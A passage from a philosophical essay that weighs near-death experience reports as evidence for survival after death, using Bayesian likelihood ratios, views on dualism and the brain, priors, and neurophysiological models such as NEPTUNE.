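He concedes that differences between cultures weaken this step slightly. He replies with a comparison from the biblical scholar Dale Allison: people who had never heard of American football would describe five minutes of a game in different ways. Patients might likewise describe the same light differently. The comparison is less helpful in explaining the clerical errors in some Indian accounts, which do not sound like poor descriptions of what Western patients see. As Baker-Hytch says, the argument also directly supports only the reality of the place where the dead are thought to go, and it bears on survival mainly through the dead relatives whom patients say they met there.

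Baker-Hytch considers the route from paranormal perception through dualism the weakest. A soul might leave the body and look around, but a living brain might also detect distant events psychically. Many dualists could not accept a travelling soul, since Descartes and others held that souls have no location. Baker-Hytch therefore compares two rather specialized hypotheses, a soul with a position and senses of its own and a brain with clairvoyance. He finds that the soul explains the reports only somewhat better, because the experiences seem similar whether the brain is mildly impaired or almost shut down. Broad thought that extrasensory perception would provide another explanation of the evidence for survival, but would also cast doubt on the ordinary scientific view of human beings, which is the main reason many people find survival improbable.

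### From strong dualism to survival

Two of the routes end by inferring an afterlife from strong dualism, a step Baker-Hytch finds compelling. Reincarnation, ghosts, a disembodied heaven and absorption into a larger consciousness all require a mind that can exist without a brain. Only resurrection might not, and he thinks even that makes more sense if a soul preserves the person's identity. Dualism is therefore very probable if there is an afterlife, but he sees no particular reason to expect it if there isn't one. So dualism, if true, would be strong evidence for an afterlife.

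This argument points in the right direction, but its strength depends on two probabilities that are less well supported than he suggests. We can't infer how probable each kind of afterlife is from a list of the ones people have imagined. Resurrection of the body has historically been the standard view in the major theistic religions, and someone who thinks survival would most likely happen that way may give dualism only an even chance if people survive.

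The probability of dualism if there is no survival is also uncertain, because a person may have other reasons to believe in dualism. Richard Swinburne, a prominent dualist, argues on philosophical grounds that souls exist, but holds that only a religious revelation can show that they continue after death. Someone who is already almost sure of dualism, whether or not there is an afterlife, learns little about an afterlife from more evidence for dualism. Baker-Hytch mentions a revival of philosophical arguments for dualism. These arguments make dualism more credible, but if they are just as strong if there is no afterlife, they also make dualism weaker evidence for survival.

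Suppose a near-death report is three times as probable if strong dualism is true as if it is false, so that its probability is 3 units with dualism and 1 unit without it. Suppose also that dualism has a probability of 0.9 if people survive death and 0.02 if they do not. The report then has a probability of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 units if people survive and 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.04 units if they do not. The likelihood ratio for survival is therefore 2.8 / 1.04, or about 2.7. If dualism instead has a probability of 0.3 without survival, the 1.04 becomes 1.6 and the ratio falls to 1.75.

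| Probability of dualism if people survive | Probability of dualism if they do not | Ratio for survival from the report | Ratio for survival from proof of dualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.7 |

Proof of dualism would multiply one person's odds of survival by 45 and another's by less than 2. Near-death evidence for dualism, however strong, cannot take anyone past the figure in the last column.

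The calculation assumes that the report bears on survival only through dualism. Once we know whether dualism is true, learning whether people survive would not change the probability of the report. Philosophers say that dualism "screens off" the report from survival. Roche and Shogenji (2014) proved in *Dwindling Confirmation* that under this condition evidence supports the last claim in a chain, here survival, less than it supports the middle one, here dualism. Without the condition, as Roche and Shogenji note in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, evidence can support one claim, and that claim can support a second, even though the evidence does not support the second.

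For example, a patient might prove that she was conscious while her brain was inactive, but add that she felt her mind fading and was almost gone when the doctors revived her. Her report would be strong evidence for dualism, but it might well count against survival. Another patient's report of meeting a dead aunt might provide some support for survival beyond what it implied about dualism.

Longer chains of inference can remove almost all the support that the reports give to survival. Take the route from paranormal perception through dualism to an afterlife. Suppose that the reports are three times as probable if paranormal perception occurs, and that such perception has a probability of 0.1 if dualism is true and 0.05 if it is false, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more likely". The ratio for dualism is then 1.2 / 1.1, or 1.09, and with the figures in the first row of the table,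 the ratio for survival is 1.08. Even if paranormal perception were certain, the odds on survival would not quite double. Baker-Hytch says that a route gives less support the more uncertain steps it has, but a single weak step can reduce the support more than several strong ones.

### What survival predicts about people who are revived

Since revived patients did not die permanently, the survival hypothesis predicts nothing about them without further assumptions. It would predict near-death experiences if we also assumed, for example, that the mind leaves when the heart stops rather than when the brain dies, has experiences straight away, and brings back memories that a recovering brain can store. The hypothesis doesn't imply any of these assumptions, since the dead might be unconscious until a resurrection, or begin a new life with no memory of leaving the old one.

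The philosopher Michael Sudduth has developed this into a general objection. In *A Critical Response to David Lund's Argument for Postmortem Survival*, Sudduth (2013) answers Lund's claim that survival is the best explanation of near-death experiences and other phenomena. Lund had argued that psychic powers in the living could not explain why patients see their own bodies from above. Sudduth replied that survival does not explain it either. A surviving mind might have no contact with the physical world, and even if it had some, there is no reason to expect it to look down from the ceiling. He also saw no reason to expect it to meet dead relatives.

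The philosopher Justin Fisher, in his teaching notes on near-death experiences, considers the more specific hypothesis that patients accurately perceive an afterlife. This predicts what patients report better than survival alone does, because it would lead us to expect heavenly scenes. But it is a much stronger claim than survival, and it doesn't easily explain why some patients report talking to people who are still alive.

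Adding assumptions can easily make a hypothesis fit the evidence. Sudduth imagines believing that an invisible old man lives in his garden. This belief predicts almost nothing, but if he adds that invisible men attract blonde women in red shirts, it predicts the many such women who have just visited him. This fit doesn't support his belief, because he has no independent reason to accept the added assumption. Astronomers also added an assumption when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. But they proposed another planet, which was a familiar kind of thing that they could look for.

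A version of the survival hypothesis with added assumptions cannot be more probable than survival itself, and will usually be much less probable. Sudduth, in *Interview on Postmortem Survival (Part 2)*, describes a trade-off in which the hypothesis gains predictive power only by losing prior probability.

One way to account for this is to average over the versions of survival, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that if death is the end, 15% of cardiac arrest survivors will report a near-death experience because of brain activity alone. On one version of survival, minds leave early and return with memories, and 45% will report one. On another, minds leave early and return with nothing, so nobody will. On all other versions, the figure stays at 15%.

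| Share of survival credence on "return with memories" | Share on "return with nothing" | Probability of a report if people survive | Likelihood ratio for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 18% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 16.5% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 30% | 13.5% | 0.9 |

The same report can count for or against survival, depending on how a person divides her credence among these versions. Sudduth objects, in effect, that nobody has independent grounds for any particular division.

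Some believers add assumptions to the survival hypothesis so that it predicts the observations. Sudduth (2024), in *The Augustine-Braude Bigelow Survival Debate*, gives the example of Richard Hodgson, a psychical researcher who wrote in 1898 that confused messages from mediums were exactly what one should expect from spirits struggling with a borrowed body. Someone could also assume that most revived patients visited the afterlife but forgot it. But an opponent can do the same for extinction by assuming that a dying brain produces exactly these experiences in exactly these patients. Both hypotheses then fit the observations perfectly, so the observations favour neither.

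Sudduth considers the reply that evidence can favour a hypothesis even if the hypothesis does not predict it. If a house is burgled and the suspects are Corbin, who smokes Cuban cigars, and Jeremy, who does not smoke, the remains of a Cuban cigar in the house point to Corbin, even though he would probably not leave one behind. The reply is correct, but the inference to Corbin relies on knowing something about his habits, and nobody has comparable knowledge of disembodied minds.

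The absence of a cigar would count slightly against Corbin, though Sudduth says it would not. If Corbin would leave a cigar at one burglary in ten, and Jeremy at one in a thousand, then finding none multiplies the odds that Corbin rather than Jeremy did it by 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.9. Likewise, if near-death reports favour the survival hypothesis, cardiac arrest survivors with nothing to report count against it.

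Edward Kelly (2016), in a review of Sudduth's book *A Philosophical Critique of Empirical Arguments for Postmortem Survival*, also replies that defenders of survival usually mean the survival of a more or less intact mind, which already includes most of the assumptions Sudduth treats as additions. An intact mind would keep its memories and attachments, so it might well want to contact its family. This helps with supposed messages from the dead, but near-death reports also need assumptions about when a mind leaves the body and whether it could come back with a memory, and the survival of an intact mind does not settle either.

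Kelly's better reply is that near-death experiences can support survival even if survival does not predict them. He argues that some happened under deep anaesthesia or during cardiac arrest, when most neuroscientists would not expect consciousness. If so, they count against the physicalist view that the brain produces the mind. That view is the main obstacle to belief in survival, so evidence against it makes survival more probable. This argument again supports survival by way of strong dualism, without assumptions about what the dead want or where they look from.

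Sudduth's own principles support this reply. He holds that evidence of the mind's dependence on the brain can count against disembodied survival without any added assumptions, because disembodied survival entails consciousness without a working brain. He also accepts that if an observation would shift the probability of a hypothesis, its absence must shift that probability in the opposite direction. A clear case of consciousness in a patient whose brain had stopped should therefore raise the probability of disembodied survival, also without added assumptions. Sudduth concludes that evidence can disconfirm a simple survival hypothesis but cannot confirm it. He may be right about messages from mediums, but evidence about whether minds need brains can do both.

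Kelly goes too far, though, in saying that survival would be impossible if physicalism were true. Van Inwagen and Zimmerman both described ways a wholly physical person might live again. The more plausible someone finds these accounts, the lower their probability of dualism given survival, and the less their probability of survival should rise in response to evidence against physicalism.

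## How probable survival is before the reports are considered

Kelly and Sudduth both think that evidence about whether minds need brains can change the probability of survival. Most of that evidence comes from injured, drugged and diseased brains, not from near-death experiences, so it belongs in the prior, together with everything else a person knows apart from the reports. Someone whose belief in an afterlife rests partly on books about near-death experiences has to set that part aside first, or she will count the same reports twice.

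### What should set the prior

In the 1925 chapter *Empirical Arguments for Human Survival*, Broad based a claim's prior probability on its content and on how well it fits the rest of our knowledge. A claim that combines two independent claims is less probable than either of them by itself. As for fit, if a bishop falls down in the street, a piece of orange peel would explain the fall as well as the devil would, but orange peel fits better with what else we know about the world.

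Broad thought survival was a fairly modest claim because it only requires that something we know existed goes on existing. But he was comparing it with two exotic alternatives: non-human spirits who impersonate the dead, and very powerful telepathy among the living. Near-death reports could be explained in more ordinary ways, by hallucination, false memory or fraud. Fisher points out that these all happen anyway, so explaining the reports with them doesn't require us to assume anything new about the world. To say that a patient accurately saw an afterlife, we would have to assume a kind of vision that needs no light entering the eyes.

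Broad found "not the faintest trace" of support for survival in ordinary experience. We believe silver still exists after it dissolves in nitric acid because a chemist can recover it, but nobody can bring back a dead person. Broad did not think this counted heavily against survival, though. If we see nobody in a room, there is almost certainly nobody there, but we cannot conclude that it contains no tuberculosis bacilli, because we would not see them anyway. He thought our failure to detect the dead fell somewhere between these cases. Every mind we know of communicates by moving a body, so a friend who survived without one might have no way to tell us.

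Broad gave little weight to the popularity of belief in survival. People find it almost impossible to imagine their own consciousness ending, and when Broad thought about his will, he caught himself picturing himself watching over the bequests. If people would believe in survival for this reason whether or not it happened, their belief is hardly evidence for it.

How probable survival seems also depends heavily on whether a person believes in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a loving and all-powerful God would probably want to give people more than a short earthly life, while survival seems unlikely if there is no God and people are wholly physical. Suppose two people agree that survival has a probability of 80% if God exists and 1% if not. If one gives God's existence a 30% chance and the other gives it 1%, their probabilities of survival are about 25% and 1.8%. These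 estimates differ only because the two people disagree about God, and near-death reports will do little to settle that disagreement.

### The dependence of the mind on the brain

A person's view of the brain matters at least as much. Keith Augustine, a critic of survival research, complains in *When Will Survival Researchers Move Past Defending the Indefensible?* (2022) that its defenders look for evidence of survival without carefully considering the evidence against it. Most of that evidence concerns how changes to the brain affect the mind.

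A stroke can take away a person's speech. Alzheimer's disease destroys memory and often changes character as it spreads through the brain. A general anaesthetic, which acts on nerve cells, can suppress awareness in under a minute. When a surgeon applies a weak current to an awake patient's exposed cortex, the patient may see flashes of light or feel tingling in a hand. Here the surgeon changes the brain first and the experience follows, so the mind cannot simply be acting on the brain.

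None of this proves that minds end with brains, but if nobody can be conscious without a working brain, we should expect brain damage to damage the mind. If strong dualism is true, and a mind can remember and recognize people without a brain, it is surprising that losing part of the brain takes these abilities away. For example, a woman with advanced dementia may not recognize her husband, yet many popular versions of survival imply that she will recognize him after the rest of her brain is gone.

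Suppose someone starts by giving strong dualism a 50% chance. She thinks survival is 50% likely if dualism is true and 1% likely if it is false, where the 1% allows for bodily resurrection. Her credence in survival is then 25.5%. Suppose also that the facts about the brain are ten times as probable if dualism is false as they are if it is true. Her credence in dualism then falls to 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and her credence in survival falls to 5.5%.

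She should not apply the factor of ten again each time scientists link another brain region to a mental ability. Someone who already knows that damage to one area removes speech will be less surprised to learn that damage to another removes the ability to recognize faces. No amount of this evidence can take her credence in survival below 1% in the example, because bodily resurrection would still be possible.

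### Whether the brain might transmit consciousness

The best-known reply comes from the American psychologist and philosopher William James. In *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898, he accepted for the sake of argument that thought is a function of the brain, but observed that "function" can mean different things. A kettle produces steam, whereas a coloured glass only changes the colour of light that comes from elsewhere. If the brain is like the glass, consciousness exists independently of it, and the brain only limits and shapes what gets through. Brain damage would then change a person's conscious life as a crack in the glass changes the light, but consciousness could still exist after the brain was destroyed.

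James argued that science establishes only that changes in the brain accompany changes in consciousness. He thought that whether the brain produces consciousness or transmits it was a further question, and that nobody could explain how either would work. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that neuroscience has proved survival impossible. It is less effective against an argument about probabilities, which requires only that the evidence be more likely if the brain produces the mind than if it does not.

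The transmission view, that consciousness comes through the brain from elsewhere, doesn't by itself predict that a stroke will remove speech and leave humour intact, or that dementia will change a person's character. It fits these facts if we add that the brain determines every detail of what comes through. William James quotes a fellow defender, the Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who claimed that this kind of explanation fits the facts as well as materialism does and that no evidence for materialism could affect its possibility. Schiller considered this a strength, but if the view would fit any pattern of brain damage, it gains no support from fitting the one we observe.

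It would be unfair to say that James invented the view to escape the evidence. He quotes Kant, who had suggested a century earlier that the body might restrict thought without causing it, long before anyone had mapped speech and vision onto the cortex. People already knew about blows to the head and strong drink, of course. The fair way to treat the view is to ask how much of a dualist's credence it deserved before the detailed evidence came in. Suppose that versions of dualism on which the mind depends on the brain in every detail made the evidence certain, and that all the other versions made it practically impossible. With the same starting figures as before, the results are these:

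| Share of dualist credence on full dependence | Dualism after the brain evidence | Survival after the brain evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 17.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 25.5% |

Evidence that the mind depends on the brain should lower a person's estimate of the probability of survival, unless that person already expected the dependence to be complete. Most people who believe in a soul that thinks, remembers and travels did not expect that.

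Complete dependence also raises a problem, because if the brain supplies a person's memories and character, the part that outlasts the brain has neither. James saw this problem. He remarked that our limitations seem to make us who we are and asked whether our spirits would be anything like us without those limitations, but he left the answer to later lecturers. A reader who doubts that such a spirit would be her might cut the chance of survival given full dependence from 50% to 10%. The probability of survival in the middle row of the table would then be 4% instead of 17.3%.

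Defenders can avoid this result by keeping memory outside the brain, but then dementia becomes harder to explain. Schiller held that the brain makes us forget, and he used this to explain the extraordinary memories of people who were drowning or dying. On that view we might expect a failing brain to release memories, yet dementia usually causes memory loss. Schiller could reply that the mind still has the memories but a damaged brain cannot express them. This is possible, but he would then have to say that a failing brain releases memories in people who are drowning and prevents their expression in people with dementia.

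James's and Schiller's views also have different implications for near-death experiences. According to James, the brain lets through the most consciousness when it is fully active and less during sleep, so a failing brain should normally let through very little. On Schiller's account, a failing brain might let through more. James allowed that the barrier sometimes drops for unexplained reasons, and he used this to account for apparitions and the powers of mediums. His view can therefore accommodate a vivid experience during cardiac arrest, but it can accommodate no experience at all just as easily.

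James listed advantages of his transmission view, including that it does not require each brain to create consciousness afresh and that it allows for an afterlife. The first may be a reason to raise the view's prior, for those who find the production of consciousness mysterious. The second is an advantage only to someone who wants an afterlife. The transmission view should keep the probability of dualism above zero, and someone with independent philosophical reasons for dualism may keep a fairly high prior for survival. The brain evidence still counts against survival for nearly everyone else.

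### Priors that people have held

Ayer attributed to Broad the view that survival had an even chance, and Broad's own words fit this. In a passage posted online as *Extract 6*, Broad wrote that he would be "slightly more annoyed than surprised" to find himself still existing after his death. He added that we can only wait and see, or wait and not see, which he considered no less likely.

But Broad's even chance already took psychical research into account, so it isn't the kind of prior needed here. He thought that normal and abnormal facts gave nothing to suggest survival and much to "counter-suggest" it, while some well-attested paranormal phenomena strongly suggested it. If he would have put survival at 1% without the paranormal evidence, that evidence must have had a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to bring him to 50%. A reader who doubts the mediums has no reason to start from Broad's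 50%.

Ayer thought survival after death was improbable but never gave a probability, while McTaggart was certain that people survive. In a 2011 Ipsos poll of 18,000 people in 23 countries, over half believed in an afterlife, 23% thought that people cease to exist, and 26% were not sure.

*Rating the Persuasiveness of Empirical Evidence for the Survival of Consciousness After Bodily Death* (Wahbeh, Delorme and Radin, 2023), a survey of academics, cites that poll. The three researchers work at the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organization that researches paranormal claims. They asked people how sure they were that "some form of consciousness" survives death, on a scale from −50 (very sure it does not) to +50 (very sure it does). The average answer was 14. They counted the 217 people who scored above 20 as believers, the 86 below −20 as non-believers, and the remaining 139 as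 uncertain.

The institute's article, *Do Academic Professionals Believe in Survival and the Paranormal?* (2023), concludes that such beliefs are common even among academics. The sample is too poor to support this. The invitation's subject line was "Do you think consciousness survives bodily death?", and the analysis included 442, or 1.6%, of the 27,607 people who opened it. People who care about the question were much more likely to answer, as Wahbeh and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all respondents in the analysis were American, 38% had trained in medicine or health, and only 12% had trained in the basic sciences. The survival of "some form of consciousness" is also a weaker claim than the survival of a person.

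The more interesting part of the survey concerns what would change people's minds. Respondents read about ten imaginary experiments and rated how persuasive a positive result would be, from −50 (not at all) through 0 (neutral) to +50 (very). The favourite was a hidden-target test. Doctors would stop patients' hearts as part of a planned procedure, while a screen near the ceiling displayed an image that nobody below could see. The test would succeed if most of the patients then picked the right image out of 20. Four of the ten average ratings were:

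| Positive result | Believers | Uncertain | Non-believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most revived patients identify a hidden image | 24.1 | 12.6 | −8.1 |
| People who have died ask mediums to contact the researchers | 16.4 | 11.8 | −9.2 |
| A child describes a dead person's sealed box | 14.0 | 12.5 | −9.0 |
| Judges accept "signs from the dead" filmed on body cameras | 4.6 | −8.7 | −36.3 |

The averages reported by Wahbeh and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that scientific evidence may be unable to persuade non-believers. Non-believers' ratings of the hidden-target test varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some must have rated it well above neutral. Others could have had a good reason to rate it low. As the researchers admit, even a spectacular success might show that a living person had clairvoyance, so a non-believer could find the result astonishing without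 thinking that it favoured survival.

Respondents also estimated how likely each experiment was to succeed. For the hidden-target test, 26% chose one in ten or better, 30% chose about one in a thousand, 24% chose about one in a million, and 21% chose "Impossible". Combined with how much success would persuade someone, these estimates set a minimum for that person's prior. Suppose someone gives the test a one in a thousand chance of success and says that success would make her 50% sure of survival. Her present credence in survival must be at least 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05%, because it includes the probability that the test succeeds and survival is true. She would contradict herself if she also said that survival has no chance at all.

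### A prior of exactly zero

No evidence can change a prior of zero, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Even a thousand successes in a row on a hidden-target test would not change it. Nor can evidence change a prior of exactly 1, like McTaggart's. But a person who gives survival one chance in a million would reach an even chance given evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million.

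Many Bayesians therefore say that nobody should give a probability of zero to a contingent claim, meaning one that is neither contradictory nor necessarily true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Besides making learning impossible, giving survival a probability of zero means that a person should see no risk in a bet where she loses her house if people survive death and wins nothing if they don't.

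The rule has exceptions. If a dart can land on any of infinitely many points, each point may have a probability of zero, although the dart will hit one of them. But people who give survival a probability of zero do so because they think it could not happen, not because they have spread their credence over infinitely many equal possibilities.

Some people give survival a probability of zero because it would break the laws of nature. This is a poor reason, since we know those laws from evidence and could be wrong about them. The science writer Michael Shermer reported in 2014 that an uncanny event connected with his fiancée's dead grandfather had shaken his skepticism "to the core". Two years later he wrote that explaining mysteries by supernatural forces could never succeed, "not even in principle". Wahbeh and colleagues take this as a sign that no evidence could move him. He may only have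 meant that anything we managed to explain would count as natural, which would still allow for a natural afterlife.

A more serious objection is that survival is incoherent. If "a person survives her own death" is contradictory, like "a bachelor is married", its probability is zero and nobody needs to examine the reports. In *The Presuppositions of Survival*, Flew opposed Bertrand Russell's claim, which he called his "anti-text", that the question of a future life belongs, at least in theory, to the special sciences. Ayer accepted a charge of incoherence against one form of survival. In his October postscript he wrote that our concept of a person makes it "actually contradictory" to suppose that people who have died return to earth, but he thought new evidence might lead us to change the concept.

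An argument that one version of survival is incoherent does not rule out the others. Van Inwagen's story, in which God secretly removes people's brains, is bizarre but not contradictory. In 1953, the philosopher H. H. Price described a world of shared, dreamlike images in which minds without bodies could meet by telepathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is enough to make disembodied survival intelligible, and calls it philosophically tenuous to rule out an afterlife as impossible.

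People can also be wrong about what is incoherent, and their credences have to allow for that. Standard probability theory does not, because it gives every contradiction a probability of zero, even one that nobody has noticed. Suppose a philosopher is 95% sure that survival is incoherent, and would give it a 2% chance if it is coherent. Her credence in survival should be about 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand, which is very low but can still change with evidence.

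### How far evidence moves different priors

The next table applies Bayes' rule to four priors. The likelihood ratios range from 1.1, for evidence that barely distinguishes survival from extinction, to 1,000.

| Prior | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.1 in a million | 2 in a million | 10 in a million | 0.1% |
| One in a thousand | 0.11% | 0.2% | 1% | 50% |
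| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 9.2% | 91% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.9% |

As long as the probability of survival stays low, the posterior is roughly the prior times the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence by everyday standards, but someone who started at one in a thousand would still be 99% sure that death is the end. This is why extraordinary claims are said to require extraordinary evidence. A ratio of 1.1 makes little difference at any prior, raising 50% to about 52% and 1% to about 1.1%.

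### Whether a small shift means anything

A person may know that evidence has made survival slightly more probable without knowing how probable it was before. Similarly, someone who guesses that a jar holds between 800 and 1,200 sweets, and then sees a child drop one in, knows that it now holds one more. If someone can't say whether her prior was 0.5% or 3%, it is falsely precise to say that a report should move her from 1% to 1.1%, but it can still be clear that her estimate should rise slightly.

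Some philosophers represent a vague opinion as an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A person with an imprecise credence updates every probability in the range by Bayes' rule. If her credence in survival runs from 0.1% to 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 moves the range to between 0.11% and 10.9%. The old and new ranges overlap almost completely, so the change will rarely affect anything she does. But every probability in the range has gone up, so she can say without qualification that survival has become more probable for her. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would move the same range to between 50% and 99.1%, and her initial vagueness would hardly matter.

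A vague likelihood ratio is a bigger problem than a vague prior. We saw that the ratio for a near-death report could be 1.2 or 0.9, depending on how a person divides her credence among versions of survival. If she can't choose between those figures, her prior range of 0.1%–10% widens to 0.09%–11.8%, and she can't say whether the report made survival more or less probable. To defend even a slight shift towards survival, she needs some reason to think the ratio is above 1, however uncertain she is about the prior.

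A range of probabilities can also be too wide. If someone claims to have no idea at all, and their range covers everything between 0 and 1, no evidence will change it, because some probability in it is always low enough to stay near 0 and another is high enough to stay near 1. And if a range includes zero, its lower end cannot move. That may describe Ayer best, since he doubted whether survival had any probability at all. If his range ran from 0 to 2%, evidence with a ratio of 1.1 would raise the top to 2.2% and leave the bottom at zero. His conviction that death was the end would then have weakened for every probability in the range except zero.

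## Whether a dying brain would produce the same reports

The likelihood ratio is easiest to estimate for a bare report, meaning a near-death report with nothing in it that anyone could check. For example, a patient might say that she left her body, felt at peace and saw a bright light, but mention no event that a nurse or a medical record could confirm. Ayer's story of the red light and the ministers of space is also a bare report.

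If a dying brain produces reports of near-death experiences by itself, we should expect them whether or not people survive death, and they are evidence about survival only if survival would change how common they are. Suppose that brain activity alone would lead 15% of cardiac arrest survivors to report a near-death experience. Suppose also that if people survive death, 1 in 17 of the other patients would report one because their minds had left their bodies. The probability of a report is then 0.15 if death is the end and 0.15 + 0.85 / 17 = 0.20 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.33.

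The result depends heavily on the first figure, the base rate of reports from brain activity alone:

| Base rate from the brain alone | Ratio if survival adds a report in 1 of 17 other patients | Ratio if it adds one in 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.14 | 1.02 |

If dying brains hardly ever produced these reports by themselves, even an uncorroborated report would be fairly good evidence of an afterlife. A skeptic therefore needs some reason to think that this rate is not tiny. She can't take the rate from hospital studies of cardiac arrest, because the reports in those studies are the evidence in dispute.

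### How a failing brain might cause the experience

The most detailed proposal is NEPTUNE, short for Neurophysiological Evolutionary Psychological Theory Understanding Near-death Experience. Martial and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Liège in Belgium, published it in 2025. They take cardiac arrest as their standard case and describe a chain of events:

1. Blood stops reaching the brain. Oxygen and glucose run low, and carbon dioxide builds up.
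2. Brain cells can no longer make enough ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, and the carbon dioxide makes the brain more acidic.
3. Neurons need ATP to pump sodium out and potassium in. As the pumps fail, and as acid opens channels that let in more sodium, the neurons fire more easily.
4. Calcium builds up inside the neurons and makes them release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. The cells also need energy or oxygen to clear most of these chemicals away, so the chemicals linger.
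5. Areas that deal with vision, memory and the sense of one's own body become overexcited, and the person has a vivid experience.

Martial and colleagues then match particular chemicals to particular features of the experience.

| Feature | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Peace | Serotonin acting on 5-HT1A receptors, endorphins and GABA |
| Vivid visions | Serotonin acting on 5-HT2A receptors, and dopamine |
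| A sense that the experience is more real than ordinary life | Dopamine |
| Detachment from oneself | Glutamate (a tentative suggestion) |
| A lasting memory | Noradrenaline, acetylcholine and glutamate |

Animal experiments support the claim that these chemicals surge. In suffocating rats, serotonin in the brain rose to as much as 100 to 200 times its normal level, and dopamine rose more than sevenfold within a minute. Dogs had raised endorphins after a lethal injection of potassium chloride, but only if they had not been anaesthetized first. Animals cannot report what they experience, however, so the claim that these chemicals produce the features of near-death experiences rests mostly on what the chemicals do in other circumstances.

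Martial and colleagues propose that the sense of leaving the body involves the temporoparietal junction, where two lobes of the brain meet near the ear. Electrical stimulation of this area on the right side has made patients feel they were outside their bodies, and stimulation on the left has made them feel that another person was nearby. Pehlivanova and Greyson object that these patients did not see their own bodies or feel able to move about without them, according to UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say*. Martial and colleagues had conceded in their original paper that the match was imperfect. They suggest that stimulating one small spot does not cause the flood of chemicals that a cardiac arrest would. That may be true, but it only explains why the experiments do not adequately test the proposal.

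NEPTUNE also draws on REM sleep, the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams. About a quarter of people have had elements of REM sleep intrude on waking life, and three studies found that people with near-death experiences are especially prone to this. They also tend to slip easily into daydreams and similar detached states. But most of these researchers questioned people only after their near-death experience, so the experience might have changed them. Martial and colleagues add that when the senses supply little information, a person's beliefs and expectations may fill in the rest.

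The evolutionary part of the theory compares the experience to an animal playing dead when it can neither fight nor flee. Birk Engmann, a critic of near-death research, questioned this because such experiences also happen when nobody is in danger. In *Reply to ‘Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research’*, Martial, Fritz, Gosseries and colleagues (2025) answer that the theory requires only some components, such as going limp, to have helped anyone survive a predator. The likelihood ratio does not depend on who is right, because a useless side effect of oxygen loss would raise the base rate as much as a useful reflex would.

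The early steps of NEPTUNE are ordinary physiology, but the later ones are hypotheses, and Martial and colleagues call the model "theoretical at present". They do not know which combination of processes is necessary or sufficient for a near-death experience, and they cannot account for apparent knowledge of the future. They also suggest that the balance between two serotonin receptors might determine whether an experience is blissful or hellish. Even if it does, a theory that could fit either outcome gains little support from the one that occurs, which is the same objection Sudduth raised against the survival hypothesis.

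NEPTUNE also does not predict how many patients will have a near-death experience. Every cardiac arrest deprives the brain of oxygen, yet most survivors report no such experience. Martial and colleagues can attribute this to differences in temperament and memory, but those differences do not give a predicted rate.

Martial and colleagues excluded dualistic theories from the start, partly because a basic tenet of neuroscience is that experience arises from the brain. That is a sensible way to organize a research programme, but leaving dualism out of the model is not evidence against it. Someone who wants to know whether the tenet is true has to look at the evidence for the model's individual steps.

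### Similar experiences in people who are not dying

The best evidence for a substantial base rate comes from people who were not dying, and whose minds therefore had no obvious reason to leave their bodies. Near-death-like experiences happen during fainting, near-miss traffic accidents and drug use, and Martial and colleagues report that these experiences seem to be as common as the classic kind. Some epileptic seizures begin with intense pleasure or the sense of a presence. Pilots have had features of near-death experiences when rapid acceleration drained blood from their brains.

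Drugs allow a more controlled comparison. In one placebo-controlled study, people given DMT, a hallucinogen that acts on 5-HT2A receptors, had experiences that overlapped substantially with near-death experiences. A separate analysis compared written accounts of 165 psychoactive substances with near-death reports. Accounts of ketamine, an anaesthetic, were very similar to them, and LSD, psilocybin and DMT also ranked high for similarity.

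The drug studies make it less surprising that a large chemical disturbance in a living brain could produce beings, lights and a sense of leaving the body, even if the brain never releases ketamine or DMT. They don't show that a dying brain makes its own supply of either drug. Nobody has found the ketamine-like substance that one researcher proposed in the 1990s, and ketamine's main action would tend to disrupt memory formation. Researchers have detected natural DMT in mammals, usually in trace amounts, though a more sensitive study found concentrations comparable to those of serotonin and dopamine.

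Sam Parnia, who led the 25-hospital study of cardiac arrest, wrote a letter with colleagues disputing these comparisons. In *Reply to ‘Recalled experiences of death’*, Fritz, Martial, Gosseries and colleagues describe the letter as claiming that the similarity came from superficial overlaps in wording. They answer that the analysis compared whole narratives rather than keywords, and that there is no evidence that the standard questionnaires systematically produce false positives.

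Parnia's side has a point about questionnaires, since two rather different experiences can get the same score on a list of 20 features. But the rest of us usually hear only a short story about peace, a light and leaving the body. If people on drugs tell similar stories, we cannot treat such a story alone as a sign of survival after death. A more detailed comparison might still find something peculiar to cardiac arrest, and then the relevant base rate would be the rate for reports with that feature.

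Parnia and colleagues also suggested that severe loss of blood flow might activate dormant pathways in the brain. The Liège researchers reply that nobody has found such pathways in humans or animals. Whether the pathways exist hardly matters to the question of an afterlife. Unless they put patients in touch with something outside the brain, they would produce the same experiences even if death were the end.

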